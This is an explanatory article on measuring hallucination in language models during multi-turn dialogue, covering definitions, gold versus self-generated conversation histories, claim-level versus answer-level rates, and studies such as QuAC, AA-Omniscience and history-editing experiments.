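# Measuring Hallucination in Language Models in Multi-Turn Dialogue

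## What a hallucination rate counts in a conversation

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by following patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Some of that text is false or unsupported but reads as smoothly as the rest. Researchers call a statement a hallucination when it is presented as fact but the chosen source of truth does not support it. That source can be a document the user supplied, a reference answer, a cited web page or the facts of the world.

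A hallucination rate is a fraction, and the people who design a test choose both the numerator and the denominator. The numerator might be the number of false statements, of false or unconfirmed statements, or of answers that contain at least one such statement. The denominator might be the number of all statements, all answers, or some subset of answers. If one of the ten statements in an answer is false, a team that counts statements would report 10% and a team that counts answers would report 100%. Conversations complicate the measurement further because every answer after the first depends on earlier messages, some of which the model under test may have written.

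### Contradicted or merely unsupported

The term "hallucination" came from computer vision, where it had the positive meaning of filling in plausible detail to sharpen or repair an image. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces that history and defines hallucination in text as output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source provided. It also keeps the distinction, from earlier work on summarisation, between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic hallucinations, which the source neither confirms nor refutes.

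Their dialogue example is about tennis. One speaker asks which player the other likes best, and a background text lists Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal, Novak Djokovic and Andy Murray as the sport's "Big Four". The reply "I like Roger Nadal the most!" is an intrinsic hallucination because it combines two players' names, which contradicts the text. Another reply picks Djokovic and adds that he has played among the world's top ten singles players. This is an extrinsic hallucination because the text doesn't mention a top ten, even though the claim is true.

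Some extrinsic hallucinations are correct and even useful. Ji and colleagues observe that dialogue researchers tolerate these hallucinations more than summarisation researchers do, because a chat partner should be engaging as well as faithful. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly allows them in dialogue, provided they introduce no false facts.

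Researchers disagree about whether the rate should include claims that can't be verified against the source. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) propose marking each claim in an answer as true, false or unknown, and say that the answer hallucinates if and only if at least one claim is false. Unknown claims therefore don't count against the model, whereas they do under Ji and colleagues' definition. The broader definition seems to fit better when a model is supposed to work from a supplied source, because the user can't tell which additions are true. But it counts an invented detail the same way as a well-known fact that the source omits, so a rate based on it is much easier to interpret when contradictions are reported separately.

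Even the labels mean different things in different papers. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses "extrinsic" for information not grounded in the model's training data, so a wrong answer to a question that Wikipedia covers is extrinsic under that definition, whatever the prompt contained. "Contradicted," for a claim that conflicts with the source, and "unsupported," for a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts, are safer terms.

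### What the answer has to agree with

Liu and colleagues open with an example in which whether the model hallucinated depends on the source used to judge it. A prompt gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarisation would say the model contradicted its source, while someone who works on general question answering would say it stated a fact. Liu and colleagues propose that every test specify what counts as true, what part of that the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two disagree, a rule they call the conflict policy.

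In a conversation, a model's claims can be checked against a supplied document, the world, or the earlier conversation. The earlier conversation is easy to overlook. Suppose a user mentions being vegetarian, and four messages later the model recommends a chicken dish "since you eat meat". An evaluator can catch this error only by checking the user's earlier message.

The candidates can also conflict with each other. For example, a user might give a chatbot a leaflet that dates a lighthouse to 1874, ask for the date, and be told 1847. If the user then asks how old the lighthouse was in 1914, "67 years" fits the conversation but contradicts the leaflet, while "40 years" fits the leaflet but contradicts the chatbot's previous answer. The best reply is "40 years, and I gave you the wrong date earlier", but a scorer that checks only for consistency with the conversation would mark it down. A test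 of conversations therefore needs a policy for such conflicts even when it has just one document.

### Who wrote the earlier answers

Write a dialogue as q1, a1, q2, a2, ..., qn, an, where each q is a user's message and each a is an answer. When the scorer grades an, the history is everything before it:

history of an = (q1, a1, ..., q(n−1), a(n−1), qn)

The questions often come from a fixed script. The source of the earlier answers, a1 to a(n−1), changes what the hallucination rate for answer an means.

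In a gold history, people wrote or checked the earlier answers, and the test treats them as correct. In the lighthouse case, the model would see 1874 as the reply to the question about the date, whatever it would have said itself. Every model then sees identical text, and any error in its answer is a new one. However, real users never talk to a chatbot with a gold history. A self-generated history contains the tested model's own replies, including its mistakes. This is closer to actual use, but each model continues a different conversation, and sometimes the next scripted question no longer makes sense.

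Some tests use another model's replies as the conversation history. Every model tested then receives the same text, with realistic mistakes, but the mistakes and style are those of the other model. Researchers can also edit a history, for example by changing 1874 to 1847 or deleting the earlier answers, and see how this affects an answer when everything else stays the same.

A small calculation shows how far gold and self-generated histories can drift apart. Say, with invented numbers, that a model hallucinates in 10% of its final answers when the history is clean and in 40% when the history contains an error, and that 30% of its self-generated histories contain one. Its rate in self-generated dialogues is then

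0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19%

while a test with gold histories would report something near 10%. Neither number is a mistake. The 40% needs care, however, because dialogues in which a model has already slipped are likely to be about harder subjects, and it might have failed at the last question anyway. Only an edited history, which adds or removes the error and leaves the subject alone, can separate the two explanations.

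### Grounded and coherent

So far the question has been whether an answer has backing. An answer is grounded if the source of truth in use supports it. It is coherent if it makes sense as a reply to this conversation, meaning that it is on topic, consistent with what came before and responsive to the last message. The two properties can come apart in either direction. Suppose the user with the lighthouse leaflet asks whether her dog can come up the tower:

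| | Coherent | Not coherent |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | "No, the tower is off limits to dogs." | "The lighthouse dates from 1874." |
| Not grounded | "Yes, as long as he stays on a lead." | "The café next door bakes its own scones." |

The reply about 1874 is useless to her. It is also perfectly accurate, so a scorer that looks only for unsupported statements gives it a hallucination rate of zero, the same as the helpful answer in the cell beside it. (There is some overlap between the two properties. If a test takes the earlier conversation as its source of truth, a reply that contradicts the conversation fails on both counts.)

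Abstention, which means declining to answer or admitting to not knowing, also scores zero. "I'm not sure about dogs" makes no claim about the lighthouse that could be unsupported. The reply is a failure because the leaflet states the rule on dogs. If the leaflet didn't mention dogs, it would be the best reply available, but the hallucination rate would be the same. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses the extreme case in a mathematical argument, where a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. In some scoring schemes, an answer with no claims gives zero divided by zero. The designer has to decide whether to drop such answers or count them as clean, and this choice affects the score of a model that abstains a lot.

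A hallucination rate can therefore fall either because the model has become more accurate or because it has started to avoid answering questions. Telling these apart requires also measuring coherence, helpfulness, or how often the model answers.

### From an answer to a percentage

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so many scorers begin by splitting it into atomic claims, each a single checkable statement. "The lighthouse dates from 1874 and costs £6" becomes two claims. In a dialogue, the splitter also has to use earlier turns. If the user asks whether the lighthouse opens in winter and the model replies "No, it closes in October", the claim must name the lighthouse, or nobody can check it on its own. If the splitter gets this wrong, the scorer grades a claim that the model never made.

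Liu and colleagues also insist on keeping "X is true" and "X is likely true" as separate claims. A splitter that strips out the "likely" will penalize a model for hedging. There is no single right size for a claim, either. "It opens daily from April" is one claim or two depending on the splitter, which changes the rate's denominator.

Next, a judge labels each claim. The judge may be a person, but at scale it is usually another language model, or a pipeline of models and web searches. The labelling closely resembles an older task called natural language inference, in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels. If the premise is the leaflet's ban on dogs in the tower, "A spaniel may not climb the tower" is labelled entailment, because anyone who accepts the premise should accept it too. "Dogs may climb the tower" is labelled contradiction, and "The tower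 has 112 steps" is labelled neutral, because the premise leaves it open. When the source is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis, entailment corresponds to supported, contradiction to contradicted, and neutral to unsupported.

Contradictions tend to be easier to detect than extra material. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* gives the example of a document that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and a summary that places it in Rome. An entailment check against the document is enough to catch this error, but judging extra material often requires outside knowledge. A neutral verdict also depends on how much of the source the judge saw. If a search misses the right page, or the judge reads only the last few messages of a long dialogue, the judge may count a well-supported claim as unsupported, which raises the measured rate even though the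 model made no error.

A current example of such a pipeline is the legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA, described in *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Models read case documents and draft memos, summaries and similar work. One judge model lists candidate false assertions, with quotes as evidence. A second, sceptical judge checks each entry against the same documents, then upholds it, dismisses it or merges it with another, and regrades its severity. The check covers contradictions of the documents, content wrongly attributed to them and specific claims about the matter that have no basis in them. It excludes citations to case law and statutes, so it would miss an invented precedent. Checking only against the case documents is defensible, but it means that "hallucinations per task" on this benchmark covers less than a lawyer might assume.

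After labeling the claims, evaluators still have to choose what to count. Suppose a hypothetical answer contains 10 claims, of which the source supports 4, contradicts 1, and neither supports nor contradicts the other 5. Counting contradicted claims gives 1/10, or 10%. Counting all unsupported claims gives (1 + 5)/10, or 60%. Counting answers that contain at least one unsupported claim gives 1/1, or 100%. The next table adds two variations.

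| The answer | Contradicted claims | All unbacked claims | Answers with any unbacked claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 supported, 1 contradicted, 5 unsupported | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| Same, with the contradicted claim removed | 0% | 56% | 100% |
| Original answer plus 10 more supported claims | 5% | 30% | 100% |

The bottom row is worrying because padding the answer with ten safe statements halves both claim-level rates without fixing any errors. Padding does not lower the whole-answer rate, but that rate is crude because it treats one slip the same as six. Liu and colleagues' rule also judges whole answers but ignores unknown claims, so it would give 100% for the top and bottom rows and 0% for the middle one.

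Whole-answer rates also rise with answer length. If each claim independently has probability p of being wrong, an answer with m claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. At p = 2%, that is about 18% for 10 claims and 64% for 50. Real errors aren't independent. In OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect and 22.0% of its responses had at least one major incorrect claim. With roughly nine claims per response, independent errors would leave at least one error in about 70% of responses. The reported rate must be lower because it counts only major errors, because errors cluster in the same responses, or both.

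In the same chart, 12.9% of claims by GPT-4o, an older model, were incorrect, and 20.6% of its responses contained a major incorrect claim. So o3 did very slightly better than GPT-4o counted by claim and slightly worse counted by response. The margins are small, but the ranking of the two models depends on which unit is used.

In a dialogue, the hallucination rate also depends on whether one counts answers or whole conversations. If a model hallucinates only in the last of three answers, the rate is one third by answer but 100% by conversation.

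### A denominator that leaves out the right answers

The most widely quoted hallucination rate at present probably misleads more readers than any of these. It comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by Artificial Analysis. There is no conversation in it. Each model gets a single question with no documents and no tools, along with an instruction to answer only if confident. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe four grades. For a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that professes uncertainty is not attempted. With c, p, i and a for the number of answers in each grade,

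accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The second denominator excludes correct answers, so the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' page for the current version, keeps that definition. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, could therefore have a hallucination rate of 81% even though its 39% accuracy was level with the best of the models then tested. Out of 100 questions, it got 39 right and 61 not right, and 81% of those 61 is about 49 wrong answers, so the 81% does not mean that four in five answers were false.

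The published rates look quite different when converted into wrong answers per 100 questions. The Claude Fable figures below come from Artificial Analysis's (2026) note on Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, and the others come from Jackson and colleagues. All four predate v1.1.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22 |
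| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5 gave the same number of wrong answers, but Haiku's hallucination rate is 26% and Fable 5's is nearly 64%. The rates differ because Haiku declined most of the remaining questions, while Fable 5 answered most of them correctly.

Under this formula, a model's hallucination rate can even rise when it learns more. A model with 66 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 12 abstentions has a rate of 22/34, or 65%. If it then learns the answers to 6 of the questions it used to decline, it has 72 right answers, the same 22 wrong ones and 6 abstentions, and its rate rises to 22/28, or 79%.

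The measure is still reasonable. It shows how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining. If the rate were divided by all questions, a model that knew most of the answers would have a low rate even if it usually guessed wrong on the rest. But the rate can mislead when people quote it without its definition. Jackson and colleagues report it alongside an index, 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a), which rewards right answers and subtracts wrong ones. The index also has a weakness, which they acknowledge. A model that abstained from every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

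Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000 and drops those that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the ones in the table. Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with 79% accuracy and a net score, the new name for the index, of 67. Those rounded figures imply about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate of about 57%. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B is third, at 8%. Going by its name, it has 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Its 8% rate means that it declined or gave a partial answer on nearly all the questions it didn't get right, which it could do without knowing much.

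## Conversational question answering: testing with correct earlier answers or the model's own

The choice between gold and self-generated histories goes back to conversational question answering, in which a program answers a series of linked questions about a passage of text. Choi, He and colleagues (2018) built *QuAC*, one of the main datasets for this task, by pairing online workers as students and teachers. The teacher could see a section of a Wikipedia article. The student, who could see only the section's heading and the article's opening paragraph, asked questions to learn what the section said. The teacher replied by copying a short stretch of the section or marking the question as unanswerable.

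In a dialogue about Daffy Duck, the student learns that he first appeared in *Porky's Duck Hunt* and then asks, "What was he like in that episode?" Nobody could make sense of that without the previous exchange, so a program facing the question needs a history. Choi and colleagues supplied the human one. Write P for the passage, q for the student's questions, g for the teacher's (gold) answers and a for the answers of the model M. The standard test is then

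gold history: ai = M(P, q1, g1, ..., q(i−1), g(i−1), qi)

The score is F1, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer. Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that the model produced, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference is "small brown bear" and the model outputs "bear", precision is 1, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5. On an unanswerable question, the model gets full marks if it labels the question unanswerable and zero otherwise. Choi and colleagues' best system scored 60.6 out of 100 with access to the previous two exchanges. A version without them scored 51.8, and people scored 80.8.

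*StructFlowBench* (2025), a test of instruction following, also uses a gold history, which it calls "Golden Context", because this makes models easy to compare. The QuAC test in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of language models, gives the model at least two of the dataset's own question-answer pairs before each question.

### Feeding a system its own answers

A chatbot in use has no teacher to correct its last answer before the next question arrives. Mandya, O'Neill and colleagues (2020), in *Do not let the history haunt you*, therefore tested a system called SDNet with its own earlier answers in place of the human ones:

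predicted history: ai = M(P, q1, a1, ..., q(i−1), a(i−1), qi)

Researchers in this field call a self-generated history with a fixed script of questions a "predicted history." On CoQA, a dataset similar to QuAC, SDNet's F1 fell from 76.0 with correct earlier answers to 71.6 with predicted history. The score dropped for all five kinds of text, from children's stories to Wikipedia.

One of their examples is a story about a girl and her dog in the woods. The question "How about the dog?" follows one about how the girl felt, and SDNet wrongly answers "little". In the gold-history test, the correct answer, "acting very interested", replaces "little" before the next question, "How did he feel?", and SDNet replies "was acting very interested". With "little" left in the history, it replies "was thinking of turning back", which describes the girl. Mandya and colleagues present this as one error causing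 another, which is probably right, but the gold history also contained the answer, almost word for word, one line before the question.

*Towards a more Robust Evaluation for Conversational Question Answering* (Siblini, Sayil and Kessaci, 2021) reports a different shortcut. It tests two systems that mark which words in the passage belonged to earlier answers. Both are built on BERT, a language model from Google. On QuAC, replacing the correct earlier answers with the systems' own predictions cut F1 from 63.4 to 53.5 for one system and from 64.4 to 54.2 for the other. Plain BERT, which ignores the history, scored 54.4, so the history gave no benefit when it contained predicted answers.

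This seems to be because answers within a QuAC dialogue rarely overlap. A system can do well by avoiding words used in earlier answers, but only if those answers were right. When the researchers marked the correct answer as already used, the first system's score dropped to 41.7. Training on histories of predicted answers raised the better system's score to 58.1. A version of BERT that saw the earlier questions but not their answers scored about the same, 58.3.

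### People talking to the systems

These experiments show that gold histories inflated the systems' scores, but they can't show which condition is closer to a real conversation. To find out, Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, had people talk to four systems: BERT with the last two exchanges added, and three more elaborate designs called GraphFlow, HAM and ExCorD. Using 100 passages from QuAC, they collected 1,446 conversations with 15,059 question-answer pairs.

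Each worker asked 8 to 12 questions without seeing the passage, then read it and marked the answers. Workers tended to mark "cannot answer" as wrong without checking, and to accept any date in reply to a "when" question. Two more people therefore judged each answer, and the majority of the three decided whether it was correct.

| | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold history (F1) | 63.2 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
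| Predicted history (F1) | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| Predicted history, rewritten questions (F1) | 54.5 | 48.2 | 57.3 | 61.9 |
| Predicted history, replaced questions (F1) | 54.2 | 47.8 | 57.1 | 61.7 |
| Live conversation (accuracy, judged by people) | 82.6 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |

The human figures can't be compared directly with the rest, because people accept correct answers that share few words with the reference, but the rankings can be. GraphFlow ranks above BERT with gold histories but below it in live conversations. ExCorD leads HAM by 2.3 points with gold histories, but people found almost no difference between the two.

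The reversal between BERT and GraphFlow is weaker evidence against gold histories than it looks, because people asked the two systems different questions. With BERT, 34.6% of the questions had no answer in the passage, and with GraphFlow only 20.6%. BERT correctly declined 95.2% of its unanswerable questions and got 75.9% of the others right. GraphFlow's figures were 72.5% and 83.2%. Those numbers reproduce the totals:

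BERT: 0.346 × 95.2% + 0.654 × 75.9% = 82.6%

GraphFlow: 0.206 × 72.5% + 0.794 × 83.2% = 81.0%

In the original QuAC data, 20.2% of questions are unanswerable. If both systems had that share and everything else stayed the same, GraphFlow would score 81.0% and BERT 79.8%, which restores the order found with gold history.

Still, the mix of questions is part of how people use these systems. BERT declined to answer 42% of the time, and Li and colleagues suggest that people who get more text back, right or wrong, find more to follow up on. A fixed script of questions can't reproduce this effect. Testing with gold histories also misranks GraphFlow when only answerable questions are counted, placing it first when human evaluation places it third.

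### Questions that no longer make sense

Predicted histories do put the four systems in the human order, but they create a new problem. In a live conversation, each question depends on what the system has just said. The questions in QuAC depend on what the teacher said:

live conversation: qi depends on q1, a1, ..., q(i−1), a(i−1)

dataset: qi depends on q1, g1, ..., q(i−1), g(i−1)

Replacing every correct answer g with the model's own answer a changes the history but not the questions. In one dialogue, the student asks for the first song by the band Frenzal Rhomb. The teacher answers "Punch in the Face", and the student then asks, "How did it fare?" When ExCorD, the best of the four systems, was asked the first question, it replied that it could not answer. The next question is still "How did it fare?", but "it" now has nothing to refer to.

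Li and colleagues found that in 100 conversations with ExCorD, using the model's own earlier answers made 23% of the questions invalid. Of these, 44% had a pronoun or phrase with nothing to refer to. Another 39% no longer fitted the conversation, such as a question about Billy Graham's "mumps diagnosis" when the system had never mentioned mumps. In the remaining 17%, the question still made sense but its correct answer had changed.

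The system was often not at fault. In 37% of the dangling cases it had given a different but correct answer to an open question, and in another 14% the gold answer merely contained extra detail that the next question referred to. A predicted-history score therefore conflates how well a system copes with its own mistakes with how well it copes with scripted questions that no longer fit its answers.

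Their repair uses coreference resolution, software that works out what a pronoun or phrase refers to. They run it on each question twice, once with the gold history and once with the predicted one. If the two runs disagree, they substitute the name from the gold history, so that "How did it fare?" would become "How did Punch in the Face fare?" They also tried replacing these questions with stand-alone versions that people had already written.

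In a manual check, the rewriting method caught 72% of the invalid questions and correctly rewrote 68% of those, so it repaired about half. One failed rewrite reads "Did they arrest Phillip Harvey Spector for doing pulled?" Even a successful rewrite has a drawback, because it gives the system the song title it had failed to find.

As the table shows, rewriting barely changes the scores and doesn't change the ranking. For each pair of systems, Li and colleagues also counted the passages on which an automatic test and the human judges preferred the same system. Tests with gold histories agreed with the judges least. Tests with rewritten questions agreed best for most pairs, usually beating tests with the human-written replacements, which were long and added distracting details. But no method reached 70% agreement for any pair (guessing would reach about 50%, ignoring ties). Most of the improvement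 in ranking came from dropping the gold answers, and rewriting added only a little.

### Gold histories and chat models

Modern chat models write free text instead of copying from a passage, and they can pick up a pattern from the conversation, so a gold history can also help them this way. *CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) tests function calling, in which a model writes a structured request to another program, such as a travel-booking service. People wrote both the user and assistant turns of 109 conversations, and the model under test continues from this human-written history at 506 points.

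Alkhouli and colleagues warn that a model can learn the style of the correct answers, or which calls tend to follow which, from the earlier turns, and that this can inflate its scores later in the conversation. They saw a possible case in Llama 3.1 405B, which seemed to do better in longer conversations. The evidence is thin, because only 25 examples had more than ten user turns and they never tested the models with the models' own earlier outputs.

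Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents*, tested four small models both with correct earlier answers and with the models' own. Fine-tuning on customer-support conversations raised the average share of successful turns from 28.5% to 47.7% when the earlier answers were correct. The fine-tuned models then worked through whole conversations on their own outputs. According to the judge, none of them successfully completed any of the 77 conversations that required tools.

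Much of this contrast would appear even if errors never spread. A typical conversation in the test had six decisions, and a model that gets each one right 47.7% of the time, independently, gets all six right 1.2% of the time. The replay also kept the user's messages fixed and accepted only exact matches for tool calls, so it still has the problem of a script that doesn't respond to the model.

Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) make a better-matched comparison in *Hy-MultiTurn*, a benchmark of long Chinese conversations. They scored 17 model configurations on the same final requests, once with each model's own earlier answers and once with GPT-5.5's, which are strong but not always correct. The score is the weighted share of requirements that the final answer meets.

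On tasks where the user keeps revising a plan, the average rose from 61.3 to 75.4 with GPT-5.5's history. On remembering a passing remark, such as owning a cat, it rose from 44.3 to 53.4. On holding back an action until conditions are met, it barely changed. Ye and colleagues attribute the lower scores on revised plans to outdated figures in the models' own summaries, which compete with the user's latest figures. The effect varied a lot by model. Kimi K2.5, in its thinking mode, went from 43.0 to 73.0 on these tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 went from 87.8 to 88.0. These results come from one run with one judge, but they suggest that the choice of history still matters for some recent models and hardly at all for others.

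### From accuracy to hallucination

Nearly all of these numbers measure accuracy or task success. A ten-point fall in F1 does not mean ten points more hallucination, because F1 also falls when a system gives a partial answer, words a correct one differently or declines a question it could have answered. The QuAC systems can only copy from the passage, so even their false answers are made of its words. A scorer that looked for "was thinking of turning back" in the story would find it, although the reply is false only when applied to the dog.

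Unanswerable questions come closer. A system that answers one anyway is presenting something as the answer when the passage contains none. Li and colleagues report how many of these questions each system correctly declined, and subtracting from 100% gives the share it answered regardless:

| Unanswerable questions answered anyway | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold history | 32% | 41% | 32% | 28% |
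| Predicted history | 39% | 67% | 34% | 32% |

All four systems did this more often when the history contained their own answers, and GraphFlow did it far more often. Some of the increase may come from questions whose meaning had changed. Still, the error counts as hallucination, and the gold-history test understated it by 2 to 26 points, depending on the system.

CONFETTI also measures hallucination. A judge model flags any value in a function call, such as an airport code, that does not appear explicitly in the conversation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 72.4% of its values passing, but only 83.1% of the values in the human-written calls passed, so the judge is either strict or often wrong. The judge checks values against the gold history, which is human-written. If that history includes a step that looks up the airport code, the code counts as supported when the model uses it. A model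 working from its own history might skip that step and guess the same code, and the judge would then count it as a hallucination.

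## Removing or replacing a model's earlier answers

A gold history removes a model's mistakes but also gives it correct answers to imitate, so researchers who want to know what a model's own answers do to its later ones edit those answers directly. They take a finished conversation, keep the user's messages, change the assistant's side, and have the model answer the last message again:

edited history: an′ = M(q1, e1, ..., q(n−1), e(n−1), qn)

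effect of the edit = score(an′) − score(an)

Here each e replaces one of the model's earlier answers, and an is its original reply to the last message. Suppose that in the lighthouse conversation the model gave the date as 1847 and then worked out an age of 67 years. A researcher replaces the wrong date with the word "Acknowledged" and reruns the last question. If the model now answers "40 years", the wrong date was probably to blame, since the leaflet and the question are the same as before. (The model might also have said "40 years" on a second try with the wrong date still there, so a careful experiment reruns the unedited conversation too.)

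What the difference means depends on the edit, because most edits change more than the model's errors:

| Edit | What else changes |
|---|---|
| Delete the whole dialogue | The user's earlier messages go, useful answers go, and the text gets shorter |
| Replace each answer with a short placeholder | Useful answers go, and the text gets shorter |
| Replace each answer with filler of equal length | Useful answers go |
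| Plant errors in otherwise correct answers | Very little, if the planted errors resemble real ones |

### Vision-language models with and without the dialogue

The experiment that measures hallucination most directly removes the earlier dialogue entirely. In *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o interviewed vision-language models, which take images as well as text. GPT-4o worked from annotations that list the objects in a picture, their attributes and their relations. It invented a user with a goal, such as finding a parking space, and asked questions that served that goal. Some were trap questions, such as asking for the colour of the cat on a desk when there was no cat. Five models of 7 to 12 billion parameters answered the questions both with the earlier dialogue in context and with each question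 on its own.

The main measures run in different directions. One, called MMHal, comes from a judge model that rates responses from 0 to 6, where 6 is best. The researchers turn this into a hallucination score:

MMHal score = 100 − 100 × (average rating / 6)

Two others compare the objects a model mentions with the annotated ones:

faithfulness = objects both mentioned and annotated / objects mentioned

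coverage = objects both mentioned and annotated / objects annotated

If a picture has ten annotated objects and a model mentions eight things, six of them real, its faithfulness is 75% and its coverage is 60%. Graph edit distance measures how much missing content must be added and how much invented content must be deleted to turn the model's description into the annotated one.

| Measure | Better when | Change when the model has the dialogue |
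|---|---|---|
| MMHal score | Lower | +11.7 points |
| Faithfulness | Higher | −5.6 points |
| Coverage | Higher | −5.7 points |
| Graph edit distance | Lower | +31.7 |

The 11.7 points correspond to a drop of 0.7 in the judge's average rating, not to hallucinations in 11.7% more answers. The graph edit distance is also hard to interpret alone, because both omissions and inventions raise it. The other measures are more informative together. The models mentioned fewer real objects, and a larger share of what they mentioned was absent from the annotations. If they had simply written more, they would probably have mentioned more real objects as well as more invented ones. Li, Wang and colleagues attribute these changes to models repeating and elaborating on their earlier claims.

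The direction of the change is more believable than its size because faithfulness, which doesn't rely on the judge's rating, also got worse. The size is less certain because, in a separate check on four models, the MMHal score correlated only weakly with the number of hallucinations that people found. The correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.33, and the −0.02 was for LLaVA-1.5, one of the five models in the history experiment.

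The cause is less clear, because removing the dialogue removes the interviewer's earlier questions as well as the model's answers. Some of those questions were traps, and a trap question about a cat puts the word "cat" in the dialogue whether or not the model went along with it. The interviewer also adapts its questions to the answers, and Li, Wang and colleagues don't report using identical questions in both conditions. So the experiment shows that these models hallucinate more when given the earlier dialogue, but it only suggests that their own answers are the reason.

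The errors don't seem to multiply. When the model answered each question in isolation, between 21% and 25% of the objects it mentioned after the opening turns were wrong. When it also had the dialogue, the share started near 26%, rose to between 30% and 32% within the first third of the conversation, and then levelled off at about 30%. If each error led to more errors, the share should have kept rising. Some of the increase may also be repetition, since an invented object, such as a cat, counts again each time the model mentions it.

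*Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of false answers. In its simulated conversations, an earlier hallucination led vision-language models to produce more. The errors were artificial and the models were small, at 7 and 13 billion parameters. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem in *MM-Snowball* with more advanced models, which rely on false text in the conversation history and neglect the image.

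### Real conversations without the assistant's side

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, removed only the model's earlier answers and kept the user's messages, whereas the image experiment removed both. They took 350 conversations of 5 to 10 exchanges each from WildChat and ShareLM, two public collections of people's chats with AI models. Four models, ranging from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered every user message after the first, with the full history and with four reduced versions of it. GPT-5 then compared the answers and judged which was of higher quality and which stayed more on topic.

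| What the model saw before the new message | Quality close to full history | On-topic score close to full history |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages and one-sentence summaries of the answers | 3 of 4 models | 4 of 4 |
| Only the previous exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| The user's messages, with a placeholder for each answer | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"Close" includes cases where models did better with the reduced history. Summaries worked well, so the gist of earlier answers seems to matter more than their full text. Removing the answers altogether somewhat lowered the quality of most models' responses.

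However, the answers in these histories came from people's original chats with other models. When Huang and colleagues gave each model its own answers instead, two of the four models, GPT-OSS-20B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, now did better without their earlier answers than with them. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B still gave higher-quality answers with the full history.

Many of the users' later messages didn't need the history. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5 sort all the later messages, and 36.4% were new requests that made sense alone, such as asking for a description of an unmade Christopher Nolan film. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback on an earlier answer, and 33.1% referred back without giving any. Averaging over all of them hides how much the follow-ups depend on earlier answers. In a test built from such chats, more than a third of the later turns would be standalone questions preceded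 by unrelated text.

### False statements that carry forward

Huang and colleagues publish individual cases alongside their preference judgments, which don't measure how often a model hallucinates. In one case, Qwen3-4B wrote a paper on novels with child narrators and included *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, which both have adult narrators. The user then pasted in an essay that mentioned neither book and asked for an abstract of it. The model listed both books among the essay's key texts. When its earlier answers were removed, it left both books out.

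Another case involves GPT-5.2 and a US programme that paid people to trade in old cars. The user supplied a link to a research paper by Mian and Sufi and asked for a summary. GPT-5.2 attributed it to Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer, who wrote a different paper that, Huang and colleagues think, probably informed one of its earlier answers. Without those answers, GPT-5.2 named no authors at all. That avoids the hallucination by saying less, and the link to the earlier answer is a guess.

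A third case is a maths problem about John, who turns 80% of an 80-foot tree into 4-foot logs, gets 5 planks from each log and sells each plank for $1.20. When Qwen3-4B learned only the tree's height, it assumed a trunk 10 inches across and calculated a volume of 44.2 cubic feet. It built on that figure for four more turns and arrived at $97.80. The right answer is $96, which it gave when it could see only the user's messages:

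80% of 80 feet = 64 feet, 64 / 4 = 16 logs, 16 × 5 × $1.20 = $96

Most of the error came from the figure 44.2, which should have been 43.6. Huang and colleagues blame the invented diameter, but it cancels out, because the usable part has 16 times the volume of one log however thick the trunk is. The invented diameter did harm because it led the model to do an unnecessary calculation, get it wrong, and treat the result as settled in later turns.

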